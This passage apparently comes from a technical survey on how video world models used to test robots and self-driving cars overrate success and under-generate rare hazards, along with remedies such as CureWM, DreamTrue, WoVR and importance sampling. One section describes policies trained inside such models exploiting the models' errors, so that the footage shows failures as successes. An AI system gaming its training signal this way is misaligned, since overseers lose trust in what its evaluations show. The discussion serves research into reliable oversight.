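The proof uses a simplified loss and shows only what the recordings permit. A trained network might still learn about early release from other scenes.

### MiraBench's altered actions

To test for optimism bias, Yang and colleagues start from a successful recording and spoil the actions in one of six ways. For example, they halve the grip commands starting 40% of the way through, open the hand while it carries the object, or tilt the wrists by 0.8 radians (about 46 degrees). Some models receive the altered motor commands, while those that accept only text receive a description of the failure, such as a robot trying to lift an apple with 0.1 newtons of force.

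Annotators then judged whether the video still showed success. The 95% intervals in the table, calculated from the number of clips, are wide.

| Model | Clips | False successes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamDojo-2B | 30 | 60.0% | 42–75% |
| Happy Horse | 29 | 37.9% | 23–56% |
| Wan2.1-14B | 29 | 0.0% | 0–12% |

Wan2.1's rate of zero is weak evidence that it predicts failure well. Its text prompt states the outcome, for example that the robot drops the apple before reaching the crate, while DreamDojo has to infer the outcome from numbers. Yang and colleagues also contradict themselves about Wan2.1. They attribute its low rate to videos too poor to show a recognisable success, but elsewhere they rate its visual quality as the best of the three models. Another of their tables lists its bias as 50%.

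The benchmark also assumes that every altered action would fail, without carrying any of them out. Xu and colleagues tested alterations of the same six types on other robots and at various strengths. In a conventional simulator, 1,196 of 1,680 altered sequences still completed the task. On a real arm, all ten sequences with a tilted wrist succeeded in one round of tests. Some of the successes that MiraBench counts as false may therefore be correct predictions.

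In their main evaluation, Yang and colleagues had a vision-language model compare late frames from the ordinary and altered videos, and counted a prediction as biased if most of the frames looked the same. After further training on recordings of a humanoid robot, DreamDojo-2B's completion rate on ordinary tasks rose from 14% to 92%, but the share of altered actions that visibly changed the outcome fell from 48.7% to 23.1%. This fits the idea that training on successful recordings makes a model more likely to predict success.

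The share for the larger DreamDojo-14B was only 12.8% before this extra training. But the model completed 18% of ordinary tasks, so most of its matching pairs probably showed the same failure twice. The automatic test counts such pairs as optimism, although "insensitivity to actions" describes them better.

### Repairing a model with failures that really happened

Xu and colleagues supply the missing pairs of actions with a method called CureWM. They take a successful demonstration, keep its actions up to a chosen moment, and alter the rest by several different amounts. They then run each version in a simulator or on a robot, record what happens, and train the model further on both the failures and the versions that still succeeded. The network's design and loss stay the same.

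Xu and colleagues ran their main test on Cosmos Policy, a world action model that also outputs a *value*, a number meant to be higher when the task is more likely to succeed. They added 242 failures and 580 successes to the 2,000 original training records from LIBERO, a collection of simulated robot tasks. They trained a baseline for the same number of steps on only the original records. They counted a prediction as optimistic if the model gave a failing sequence a value above 0.5, and as a false alarm if it gave a successful one 0.5 or less.

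They also report the AUROC, which measures discrimination without a threshold, because both rates depend on the threshold. The AUROC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen successful sequence a higher value than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counted as half. A perfect model scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5.

The table compares the baseline with the main CureWM model. The additional training data came only from the Goal tasks.

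| LIBERO tasks | Optimism | AUROC | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 79.6% → 30.2% | 0.495 → 0.743 | 31.0% → 38.0% |
| Spatial | 64.0% → 47.7% | 0.522 → 0.629 | 36.3% → 35.0% |
| Object | 53.9% → 37.4% | 0.466 → 0.587 | 57.4% → 59.4% |
| LIBERO-10 | 2.5% → 2.5% | 0.483 → 0.493 | 99.1% → 99.4% |

The test on the Goal tasks used 484 failures and 1,196 successes. The repaired model gave a warning for about 338 of the failures and 454 of the successes, so 43% of its warnings were right, compared with 21% for the baseline. Three more training runs did worse than the main one, and optimism averaged 38% over the four runs. Most of the test sequences came from demonstrations in the original training data. Only 53 of the failures did not, and on these optimism fell from 28.3% to 11.3%.

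The gains were mostly in three types of failure: weak grips, early releases and tilted wrists. For shaking during contact, the AUROC stayed at about 0.5. For tilted wrists, it rose from 0.41 to 0.72, but false alarms also rose, from 35% to 68%, so the model seems to have partly learned to treat any tilted wrist as a failure. When Xu and colleagues left tilted wrists out of the additional data, the model's optimism about them rose in one of two test groups. An overseer therefore can't assume that a model corrected for some types of failure will recognise others.

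### Why pessimism is not accuracy

On LIBERO-10, a set of longer tasks, the model gives almost every sequence a low value. It predicts success for only 2.5% of failures, but it also predicts failure for 99.4% of successes, and its AUROC is no better than guessing. The 2.5% figure would therefore be misleading on its own. The low values may be partly due to how they are defined, because training discounts a success by a factor of 0.99 for each remaining step. Even a certain success 69 steps away has a target value just below 0.5.

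Mislabelled training data can produce the same false caution. Xu and colleagues trained another version with every altered sequence labelled a failure, including the 580 that had succeeded. On the failures in its training data, optimism fell to 10.3%, lower than CureWM's 16.9%. But its average value for successful actions was only 0.147. On new sequences, the average gap between successes and failures was 0.103, compared with 0.282 for CureWM. To label the sequences correctly, researchers have to carry out the altered actions and see which ones fail.

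The choice of failures matters too. In a separate comparison, Xu and colleagues trained one model on 140 failures from the policy's own runs and another on 140 altered demonstrations. The gap in value was 0.014 for the model trained on the policy's failures and 0.124 for the model trained on altered demonstrations. The policy's failures differed from its successes from the first action onwards, so they didn't isolate the effect of a single change as the altered demonstrations did. The two sets also contained different kinds of failure, which may also explain part of the difference.

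### The score improves more than the picture

These results concern a number that Cosmos Policy outputs, but an overseer watches the video. To measure optimism in the video, Xu and colleagues compare the latent of its last frame, *ẑ*, with the latents of the recorded success, *z*⁺, and the recorded failure, *z*⁻:

*s* = *d*(*ẑ*, *z*⁻) − *d*(*ẑ*, *z*⁺)

Here *d* is the average squared difference. A positive *s* means that the video ended closer to the success, which counts as optimistic if the actions really failed. On 231 of the LIBERO failures, the share of optimistic values fell from 72.7% to 28.1%, while the share of optimistic videos fell only from 55.8% to 45.0%. The model often assigned a low value to an action and still generated a video that ended like a success.

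The video improved more in a test where a real robot arm had to pick up a cup and move it. For CureWM, Xu and colleagues trained Ctrl-World on 90 failed runs, 24 altered runs that had succeeded, and 31 ordinary successes. They trained the baseline on only the ordinary successes. Over two rounds of tests, the baseline's video ended closer to success for 27 of 30 failing sequences, compared with 10 of 30 for CureWM's. In one example, the real gripper dropped the cup. CureWM showed the drop, while the baseline showed the gripper still holding the cup.

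Three people outside the project also watched videos from the first round without knowing the real outcomes. By majority vote, they judged 8 of 15 failing sequences successful in the videos from the model adapted only to the scene, and none in those from CureWM. The latent measure had counted 13 and 6 successes, so it overestimated how often viewers would see one. The same people recognised all five of the successful sequences they saw from CureWM, which suggests that CureWM wasn't predicting failure every time.

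The evidence covers two objects on one arm, and training on the cup did not improve predictions for a cube. Xu and colleagues also haven't tested whether the repair brings the ranking of policies in simulation closer to their ranking in real trials.

Training a world action model on failed runs can also harm the robot's behaviour. Cosmos Policy uses the same network to predict what will happen and to produce actions, so it can learn to imitate the failures. In another set of simulated tasks, 5,000 steps of training that included failed grasps reduced its success at opening drawers from 28 in 30 attempts to 17. When Xu and colleagues stopped training it to reproduce the failed actions, it succeeded 20 times.

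### Correcting implausible videos without new trials

Recording failures on a real robot takes time and can damage equipment. *DreamTrue* (Li, Li et al., 2026) instead trains on videos that the model itself generates from altered actions. The method changes the final position of the robot's hand, calculates the joint movements needed to reach the new position, and has the model generate a video of the result. The true outcome is unknown, but some errors are still visible, such as a cup that rises with a gripper that missed it.

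Li and colleagues collected people's judgments of such defects and used them to train a vision-language model as an automatic judge. They then used reinforcement learning to train the video model to generate videos for which the judge predicted fewer defects. On 160 altered actions, annotators found faulty interactions between robot and objects in 48.1% of the videos before the reinforcement learning and 6.3% after it.

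The judge has no recording to compare with, so it can't detect a believable video of the wrong outcome. But Li and colleagues also compared predicted outcomes with those in RoboTwin. Four policies attempted three two-armed tasks in easy and hard settings, with ten attempts for each of the 24 combinations. DreamTrue and Ctrl-World each generated videos from the recorded actions, and people judged whether the task succeeded. For each combination, the success rate in Ctrl-World's videos differed from RoboTwin's by an average of 12.9 percentage points, and the rate in DreamTrue's by 7.1. Of the 144 attempts that failed in RoboTwin, Ctrl-World showed 26 as successes and DreamTrue showed 12.

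These figures compare two different models, not one model before and after the correction. DreamTrue's training data also included RoboTwin recordings, which may explain some of its advantage. The actions came from completed runs, so the policies never reacted to the generated frames, whereas in a closed loop they would.

DreamTrue's overall success rate was only 0.4 points too high, partly because its errors cancelled out. It showed 12 failures as successes and 11 successes as failures. For an overseer checking for one particular hazard, an error elsewhere doesn't make up for a missed failure.

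### What a policy learns inside an optimistic model

Optimism bias does more damage when engineers use the world model to train a policy as well as to test it, because reinforcement learning favours whatever actions the model shows succeeding. Suppose a careful grasp works 70% of the time in both reality and the model, while a hasty grasp works 10% of the time in reality but 90% in the model. Training moves the policy from the careful grasp to the hasty one, which raises the policy's success rate to 90% in the model but lowers it to 10% in reality.

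Removing the average bias would not solve this problem, because training would still favour the actions that the model overrates. Suppose 100 grasps each work half the time in reality, but the model shows 50 of them working 30% of the time and the other 50 working 70% of the time. The model's average is exactly right, but the policy will settle on a grasp that the model overrates. Ha and Schmidhuber's policy similarly exploited its model's errors when it found a way to play in which the simulated monsters never fired.

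*WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) points out that the search also leads the policy to try actions that the model's training recordings don't cover, and the model's predictions for them get worse. A rising success rate in the simulator where the policy trained is therefore poor evidence that the policy has improved, and the footage will show the exploited error as a success. A separately trained simulator might expose the error, but unlike real trials, it may have the same bias if its recordings also consist mostly of successes.

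### Starting near the decisive moment

WoVR's main remedy is to generate less video before the decisive moments of a task. Jiang and colleagues start some simulated runs from recorded frames near those moments, especially where the current policy has failed, rather than starting every run at the beginning. A run might begin with the gripper already beside the cup. If each pass of the model had a 2% chance of introducing a lasting error, the chance of at least one such error would be 33% after 20 passes and 8% after four.

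The training rule strengthens the effect. It compares a group of simulated runs, makes the actions in the better runs more likely, and divides each run's contribution by its length. Each step of a short run therefore counts for more than a step of a long run, in which the video has had more time to drift.

A late start reduces accumulated errors, but it can't correct a wrong prediction of the contact. If the model predicts that a loose grip will hold, the video will still show the cup rising.

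Jiang and colleagues address that problem more directly in two other parts of their method. They train the world model on the policy's own runs rather than only on demonstrations, and those runs presumably include many failures. After a first round of training the policy in simulation, they collect more runs from the improved policy and update the world model with the real results of its new actions.

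WoVR was tested on LIBERO with a policy that had first learned from one demonstration per task. Each method could use up to 2,500 runs in LIBERO itself for each group of ten tasks. The original policy succeeded 40.5% of the time on average. Reinforcement learning directly on the 2,500 runs raised this to 44.6%, an earlier method that trains in a video model reached 50.9%, and WoVR reached 69.5%. On the longest tasks, where errors have the most time to accumulate, the success rate stayed at 13.8% with the earlier method and rose to 35.8% with WoVR. WoVR's world model also generates better video than the earlier method's, so these comparisons don't show how much of the gain comes from the late starts.

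## Why rare hazards are missing from sampled futures

Even a world model with no bias towards success can produce videos that reassure an overseer but leave out a rare hazard. Suppose that on one stretch of road, a child runs out from between parked cars once in 100,000 drives, and no child appears in any of the generated videos. Engineers may have sampled too few futures, the model may give the child too little probability, or the sampling settings may favour typical outcomes. Generating more videos fully solves the problem only if the small sample was the only cause.

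### How many rollouts it takes

If a hazard has probability *p* in each rollout and the rollouts are independent, the chance that *n* rollouts show none is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*np*)

If a child appears in 1 of every 100,000 futures, even a perfect model has about a 90% chance of showing no child in 10,000 rollouts. An overseer who watches 10,000 videos without seeing a child has therefore learned very little. The overseer would need about 300,000 rollouts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one child, or about 3 million if the model makes the child ten times too rare.

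RoboWorld takes 86 seconds of processor time per run, so 300,000 runs would take about 7,200 hours on one H100. A person would need 2,500 hours to watch them at 30 seconds each. An automatic judge is faster, but if it wrongly reports a child in one video out of 1,000, engineers will have to find about three real cases among 300 false alarms.

Measuring how often a hazard occurs takes more rollouts than seeing it once. Subedi, Reichelt and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Diffusion Models to Rare Events with Sequential Monte Carlo*, give the relative error of such an estimate as 1/√(*np*), where *n* is the number of rollouts and *p* is the probability that the hazard occurs in any one of them. If that probability is 1 in 100,000, the relative error is 58% with 300,000 rollouts, and reducing it to 10% takes 10 million.

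Road testing has the same problem. Suppose that human drivers cause one death per 100 million miles. A car that was just as dangerous would still have a 5% chance of driving 300 million miles without a death, so a car would have to drive about that far without one to show with 95% confidence that it is no worse. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, calculated that automated vehicles would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. That would take existing fleets tens or even hundreds of years.

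A post on a system-safety mailing list, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, objects that developers know more about a car than its mileage before they put it on the road. The post proposes starting from the confidence they already have and asking how much the driving adds. It still concludes that strong safety claims are hard to prove.

Waymo reports nearly 200 million fully autonomous miles on real roads and billions in virtual worlds. Billions of simulated miles are enough to produce many rare events, but they can only show how often those events happen in the simulator.

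### Models that give a hazard too little probability

Driving recordings include few collisions. One reason, according to *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), is that drivers and safety operators resolve most conflicts before they escalate. A model trained on these recordings may show dangerous scenes ending well, like a robot model trained on successes.

Generative models can also misrepresent rare events that are in their data. According to *Radial Tail Repair* (2026), they may reproduce the bulk of a distribution well while getting the frequency or size of its extremes wrong. *Enhanced Low-Density Region Exploration in Classifier-Guided Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that diffusion models tend to under-represent uncommon cases.

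To measure the error, researchers need events whose true odds they know, so they use dice, roulette wheels and similar devices. Sadeghi, Seidenschwarz and colleagues (2026), in *CaliBench*, gave six video models the opening image and text prompt for each of nine such scenes. Each model generated 32 videos per scene, which differed only in their random seed, and a vision-language model read off the outcomes. The error measure is the total variation distance, the share of probability that is in the wrong place:

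TV = ½ Σᵢ |*p̂*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ|

Here *p̂*ᵢ is the share of readable videos that show outcome *i*, and *p*ᵢ is its true probability. A die that always lands on the same face scores ½ (5/6 + 5 × 1/6), or 0.83, and Veo 3.1 got that score. Of the 44 combinations of model and scene with enough readable videos to test, 28 differed from the true odds by more than chance would explain. The models usually concentrated on a few outcomes. But results varied widely between scenes. HappyHorse sent a ball left and right equally often at a fork but scored 0.80 on the die.

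*PAWBench* (Pu, Zhuo and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models with 50 videos per scene. In the 25 scenes with known odds, the average distance between the models' outcome frequencies and those odds was 0.312. In 99% of simulations of perfect models, chance alone produced a distance below 0.092. Another 25 scenes had a known list of possible outcomes but no known odds, and the models showed between 42% and 72% of those outcomes on average. Generating up to 100 videos per scene usually produced more of the possible outcomes but hardly corrected their frequencies.

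Neither benchmark tests outcomes nearly as rare as 1 in 100,000. The rarest outcome in CaliBench's roulette scene, a green pocket, has a probability of 1 in 37, and even a perfect model would show no green in 42% of sets of 32 videos. These results make it likely that video models generate rare hazards too seldom, but they don't show by what factor.

### Training that rewards the likeliest outcome

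Further training can make the neglect worse. Li and Chen (2026), in *Comparing Each Generation with Independent Siblings Gives Video World Model Post-Training*, explain why with a scene in which a falling cloth touches an object in 60% of possible futures. Training rewards the model when its video agrees with the one recorded future. If the model shows contact in a share *m* of its videos, the expected agreement is

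0.6*m* + 0.4(1 − *m*) = 0.4 + 0.2*m*

This is highest at *m* = 1, so the model gains by always showing contact. For a hazard with a probability of 1 in 100,000, the model gains by never showing it.

Some published models trained to match recordings of falling objects show this effect. The predicted paths became more accurate, but the spread of predicted landing times shrank from 81% of the correct spread to between 63% and 74%. Bardhan and colleagues also rewarded similarity to a single recording when they retrained Ctrl-World, so their method may have the same side effect.

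Li and Chen's remedy compares each generated video with others from the same opening. It rewards a video more for matching the recording if the video's outcome is rare among the others, and penalizes it for resembling them. The expected reward is then highest when the model's outcome frequencies equal the real ones. Compared with the strongest method of another type, the remedy reduced the error in landing times by 9% to 10% on three of four video models. It also reduced the error in estimated robot success rates by 13%. But the extra weight for a rare outcome can't exceed seven when the model generates eight videos at a time, and an outcome that never appears in a recording gets no extra weight.

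*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* addresses the shortage of recordings by training a model on real accident videos as well as routine driving. This gives the model examples of how accidents unfold, but the share of accident videos in training also affects how often the model generates accidents. Pu and colleagues trained five versions of a video model on falling pencils, with left falls making up between 0% and 100% of the videos. An upright pencil should fall left half the time, and a pencil already leaning left should always fall left. With 20% left falls in training, the upright pencil came closest to an even split, but the leaning pencil fell left only half the time. With 80%, the leaning pencil always fell left, but the upright one also fell left in 98% of videos.

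Adding crashes to the training data could similarly make a driving model show crashes in scenes where they are unlikely. The model has to learn which scenes lead to crashes, and a larger share of crash videos doesn't guarantee that it will.

### How guidance favours typical outcomes

CaliBench and PAWBench ran the models at their default settings, so the results reflect both what a model has learned and the effects of those settings. One of these settings is the weight *w* in classifier-free guidance, which Genie 2 uses to strengthen its response to actions. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022), which introduced the method, presents it as a way to trade variety for image quality.

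Sadeghi and colleagues varied the guidance weight for one model, Cosmos3-Super, and one scene, the rolling die. They generated 32 videos at each of seven weights, four of which appear in the table. At a weight of 1, guidance has no effect.

| Guidance weight | Readable videos | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 66% | 0.17 |
| 3.0 | 97% | 0.34 |
| 6.0 (default) | 97% | 0.31 |
| 9.0 | 100% | 0.51 |

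With 21 readable videos, a fair die would score about 0.2 on average, so without guidance this model's rolls looked no worse than chance. At guidance weights of 3 and above, sixes almost disappeared. Lowering the weight brought them back but left a third of the videos unreadable. The sample is too small to rule out a moderate bias at the lowest setting, but the bias at the default weight seems to come largely from guidance.

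Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, work out the effect for a simplified model. Guidance stretches the model's distribution, which exaggerates the differences between outcomes, and also multiplies it by a factor proportional to

exp( −[(*w* − 1) / 2*w*] · ‖ε‖² )

Here ε is the starting noise that leads to a given output, measured in standard deviations. Probability shifts from outputs that need unusual noise to outputs that come from noise near zero.

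The consequences for a rare outcome are clearest in one dimension, with one common outcome and one rare outcome far apart. If the rare outcome has probability *p* without guidance, the simplified model implies that its probability with guidance is about

1 − Φ(√*w* · Φ⁻¹(1 − *p*))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At *w* = 2, an outcome with a probability of 10% drops to 3.5%, and one with a probability of 1% drops to 0.05%. An outcome with a probability of 1 in 100,000 drops below one in a billion. Video models are far more complicated, so these figures are no estimate for a real simulator. They do show how a setting that barely changes common outcomes could make a rare one vanish.

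Pfrommer and colleagues tested their theory on image models. They used prompts that, without guidance, produced two versions of a picture almost equally often, such as a subject facing left or right. As the guidance weight rose, the favoured version became more common, but the other didn't disappear. Because the test started from even splits, it gives little evidence about outcomes that were rare to begin with.

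*Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models* (2025) finds that guidance suppresses weaker outcomes mainly in the early denoising steps and reduces variety within each outcome in the late ones. It recommends concentrating guidance in the middle steps. Less guidance can make the video follow the actions less closely, so engineers building a simulator would also need to check for this.

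### Oversampling a hazard and correcting for it

Engineers can make a hazard common in their tests and then correct for having done so. The method is called importance sampling. They draw *N* rollouts *x*ᵢ from a distribution *q* in which the hazard *E* is frequent, and estimate its probability under the ordinary distribution *p* as

*P*(*E*) ≈ (1/*N*) Σᵢ **1**[*x*ᵢ ∈ *E*] · *p*(*x*ᵢ) / *q*(*x*ᵢ)

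The term **1**[*x*ᵢ ∈ *E*] is 1 if the rollout contains the hazard and 0 otherwise. The ratio *p*/*q* is the rollout's weight.

Suppose engineers place the running child in one rollout out of ten instead of one in 100,000. Each rollout with a child has a weight of 0.00001/0.1, or 0.0001. If the car hits the child in 200 of 10,000 rollouts, the estimated collision rate is 200 × 0.0001 / 10,000, or two per million drives, with a standard error of about 7%. Ordinary sampling would need about 100 million rollouts for the same precision.

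This works in a simulator such as AlpaSim, where engineers decide how often the child appears and everything else follows the usual rules. The rest of the rollout then has the same probability under *p* and *q*, so it cancels out of the weight. The figure of 1 in 100,000 has to come from observing real streets, and if it is wrong by a factor of ten, the estimated collision rate will be wrong by the same factor.

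It is harder when the hazard arises inside the video model, because a diffusion model can generate a video without providing a practical way to calculate its probability. Subedi and colleagues get round this by keeping track of the denoising steps. They steer each step towards the rare event by shifting the average of a normal distribution by a known amount. The weight is the product over all the steps:

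∏ₖ *P*(*x*ₖ₋₁ | *x*ₖ) / *Q*(*x*ₖ₋₁ | *x*ₖ)

*P* is the probability density of the step without steering, and *Q* is its density with steering. The method also duplicates samples with high weights and drops those with low weights. The estimate is correct on average however bad the steering is, but worse steering makes it noisier.

Subedi and colleagues used the method on a diffusion model of the climate to estimate how often extreme heat and drought coincide in the region of the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave. For events with probabilities from 1 in 1,000 down to 1 in 100,000, it was between 9 and 1,413 times faster than ordinary sampling. To use it on driving video, engineers would need a numerical measure of danger that can steer a half-denoised video, such as the distance between the car and the child. The method would also estimate the event's probability in the model, which may differ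 from its probability on real roads. If the child appears ten times too rarely in the model's videos, even an accurate estimate of the model's probability will be ten times lower than the real one.

### The elephant and the tornado

Waymo's world model has generated scenes of a car meeting an elephant and a car meeting a tornado. These scenes show that the model can draw such events, but they can't be used to estimate how often the events occur, because nobody knows the sampling density. To weight a prompted video, engineers would have to know how likely the model was to generate it with the prompt and without it.

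Even a perfect prompt would not tell the engineers how often a hazard occurs. Suppose the prompt "elephant" makes the model sample exactly from its ordinary futures that contain an elephant, and let *P*(*E*) be the probability that an ordinary future contains one. Each such video is then 1/*P*(*E*) times as likely as before, so correcting for the prompt means weighting it by *P*(*E*), which is the frequency the engineers wanted to find.

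Testers could take the frequency of a rare hazard from outside records instead of from sampled videos. If cars come within sight of a tornado once in 50 million miles and the policy fails in 2% of generated encounters, it would fail this way once in 2.5 billion miles. This estimate is valid only if the generated encounters are a fair sample of real ones. A prompt may mostly produce a typical tornado in the middle of the picture, while the dangerous cases involve flying debris at night. Video models also often fail to produce what the prompt specifies. When Pu and colleagues named the outcome they wanted, four models produced it in only 37.6% to 58.1% of videos.

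Waymo argues that most driving simulators learn only from their company's own recordings, whereas Genie 3 learned from a very large and varied set of videos. It can therefore generate situations missing from Waymo's driving records, such as an encounter with an elephant. However, the training videos don't establish how often such situations should appear in simulation, since people film and share unusual events far more often than ordinary ones.

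A generated event can also look plausible but have the wrong dynamics. Another of Waymo's scenes shows a vehicle with furniture stacked precariously on top. To test the car behind it, the model has to predict whether and when a chair falls, and how far it slides. *The Flip Test* (2026) gives 11 video models pairs of almost identical opening frames that should lead to different outcomes, such as a box that falls in one and stays up in the other. On simulated scenes, the best average for any type of task was 13.3%, and no model solved any pair with a box. In one of these pairs, six models made the box fall both times.

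The test covered general video models, not Waymo's, which may do better on roads. Appearance may also matter most for some hazards. An elephant standing still in the lane mainly tests whether the policy recognises an obstacle and brakes. But if the elephant charges, the result depends on how elephants move, and few videos show one charging a car.

### Searches that find examples

Instead of waiting for a failure, engineers can search for one. Lee (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, describes a method that uses reinforcement learning to look for the likeliest way in which a system could fail. In simplified form, it chooses a sequence of disturbances *d*₁, …, *d*ₙ to maximise

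Σₜ log *p*(*d*ₜ), subject to the run ending in failure

A disturbance might be a pedestrian's sudden step or an error in a sensor reading, and *p* is its probability under a model of ordinary conditions. The method requires no knowledge of the system's inner workings. Lee used it to search for the most likely mid-air near misses with a prototype system that warns aircraft of collisions. A variant searches for failures that occur in one system but not in another, which could help engineers compare a new policy with the one it replaces.

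*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applied the method to driving. Deep reinforcement learning found likelier failures than Monte Carlo tree search, an older search method, and did so more efficiently. But Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, report that the search tends to find accidents no driver could have avoided, and to keep finding the same types. When they added knowledge about driving to the search, it found a wider range of failures.

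Even if a search finds the most likely failure, we can't work out the overall failure rate from it. If there are 1,000 other ways to fail, each half as likely, together they are 500 times as likely as the one the search found.

Steering a video model towards danger has similar problems. The survey *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026) warns that steering can produce implausible scenes by maximising a proxy for danger, or keep generating a narrow set of cases.

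Generated hazards are still useful when engineers don't need to know how often they occur. *M4World* (2026) generated 500 ten-second clips of lorries carrying trees and added them to 50,000 real clips. An object detector trained on the mixture missed fewer of these lorries and did as well as before on ordinary scenes.

*ReactBench-AD* (2026) tests how six driving models react to objects that appear in their path, and finds that they react weakly and often barely at all. This failure needs fixing however rare such obstacles are. Brief training on edited scenes substantially improved the braking of one of the models, ReCogDrive, including in fully real scenes.

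### Searches that give rates

*OpenLongTail* (2026) ran Nvidia's driving policies in AlpaSim on difficult scenes, such as complex intersections and work zones. Alpamayo 1.5 had a collision in 61.1% of them, compared with 6.9% of the scenes that Basant and colleagues used. The 61.1% is a failure rate for that selection of scenes, not an accident rate for ordinary driving. To estimate an ordinary rate, engineers would need to know how often each kind of scene occurs and whether the selected ones are typical of their kind.

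Methods that keep track of sampling probabilities can estimate the rate of rare hazards. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) and *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) apply rare-event sampling to automated vehicles.

Dense reinforcement learning makes the surrounding traffic more dangerous by training the other vehicles only on the moments that matter for safety. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) uses it to estimate crash rates for three automated vehicles, and reports the error margin and the number of tests needed for each. If engineers know how often drivers cut in during ordinary traffic and how often the trained vehicles do, they can weight each crash to correct for the difference.

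A video model that generates the traffic as well as the pictures has no list of manoeuvres and their probabilities. Engineers would have to calculate the weights from the denoising steps, as Subedi and colleagues do, and then compare the model's frequencies with those on real roads. For the rarest hazards, that comparison requires about as many miles of driving as Kalra and Paddock's road tests.

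## Turning an agent's latent forecast into pictures

Generating enough video to find a rare hazard can take thousands of hours of computing. Agents that learn from large numbers of predicted futures usually avoid this computation by predicting latents without turning them into pictures. An overseer needs a decoder to watch such a forecast. The decoded pictures may show things that the latent did not determine, or leave out things that affect the agent's actions.

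### How Dreamer learns without pictures

Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2019) introduced the first Dreamer agent in *Dream to Control*. The table lists the main parts of the third version, which Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) describe in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*.

| Part | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | previous memory, latent and action | *h*ₜ |
| Encoder | *h*ₜ and the camera image *x*ₜ | latent *z*ₜ |
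| Latent dynamics | *h*ₜ | predicted latent |
| Reward head | *h*ₜ and *z*ₜ | predicted reward |
| Decoder | *h*ₜ and *z*ₜ | reconstructed image |
| Policy | *h*ₜ and *z*ₜ | action *a*ₜ |

Future camera images don't exist yet, so a forecast uses the predicted latent in place of *z*ₜ. The policy trains on 16-step forecasts. The reward head scores those steps, and another network estimates the rewards after them. Latents use so little memory that even the first version could run thousands of forecasts in parallel.

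No part of the agent uses the reconstructed image as an input. Engineers could therefore delete the decoder from a finished agent without changing any of its actions. They need it during training because of what it does to the encoder. Leaving out a term for whether the episode continues, the world model's loss at each step is

*L* = −ln *p*(*x*ₜ | *h*ₜ, *z*ₜ) − ln *p*(*r*ₜ | *h*ₜ, *z*ₜ) + *D* + 0.1*R*

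The first term is large when the decoder can't rebuild the image *x*ₜ, and the second is large when the reward head mispredicts the reward *r*ₜ. *D* falls as the dynamics part gets better at predicting the encoder's latents, and *R* falls as the encoder produces latents that are easier to predict.

Without the first term, the encoder could discard most of the scene. For example, in a game where the reward is almost always zero, a latent with no information about the scene would predict the reward well. *MuDreamer* (2024) explains that the first term makes all the information about the image pass through the model's hidden state. *R* has the opposite effect, because the encoder can lower it by dropping details that are hard to predict.

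A trained Dreamer agent encodes the current image and its policy chooses an action without looking ahead. A decoded forecast is therefore closer to footage from an outside simulator, and is not a plan the agent has compared with others. But the policy learned from forecasts like it, so it can help explain the policy's habits, such as gripping too loosely.

### Dreamer 4

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) replaced Dreamer's small world model with a much larger one that generates each latent frame in four denoising steps. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes the larger model as more expressive than the earlier ones but slower to sample from.

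The encoder and decoder first learn to reconstruct video. The policy and the reward head later join the same transformer as the world model. They can use the world model's activations, but the world model receives neither their activations nor the task. Its predictions therefore depend on the actions and not directly on the goal, so decoding them gives a forecast rather than a picture of the goal. To guard against optimism bias, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap trained the world model's predictions only on an unselected sample of recordings, while giving the policy extra recordings of completed tasks.

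Dreamer 4 learned Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded human play, without playing the game itself. In 1,000 test games of an hour each, it made an iron pickaxe in 29% and found a diamond in 0.7%. No earlier agent had found a diamond after learning only from recordings.

People also tried to carry out 16 tasks inside the world model, seeing only the decoded frames. They completed 14, compared with five in the best earlier Minecraft model. For those 14 tasks, prediction and decoding preserved enough information for a person to act on. But items in the player's inventory were sometimes unclear or changed over time, which could be a fault in the predicted latents or in the decoder. Engineers could investigate by encoding and decoding a real inventory screen. If the items stay clear, the predicted latents are probably at fault.

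### Planning by comparing features

Meta's V-JEPA 2 has no decoder, even during training. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (*V-JEPA 2*, 2025) trained its encoder on more than a million hours of internet video by hiding parts of each clip and predicting the encoder's own features for the hidden parts. These features are latents that are not trained to reproduce the picture. A second network, V-JEPA 2-AC, then learned from under 62 hours of robot recordings to predict the next frame's features from the current frame's features, the arm's pose and an action.

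To plan, the robot needs a photograph of the goal, such as the cup in its new place. It searches for the actions *a* that minimise

*E*(*a*) = ‖*P*(*a*; *s*, *z*) − *z*(goal)‖₁

where *P* is the prediction from the arm's pose *s* and the current features *z*, and the bars stand for the sum of absolute differences. In each round, the planner samples 800 actions, keeps the ten with the lowest *E*, and samples the next round near them. After ten rounds it carries out the resulting action, takes a new photograph and plans again.

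Assran and colleagues compared this with planning in Cosmos, a video model they had also trained on robot recordings. Each success rate comes from ten trials.

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Cosmos |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 80% |
| Grasp a cup | 60% | 0% |
| Grasp a box | 20% | 20% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 0% |
| Pick up and place a box | 50% | 0% |

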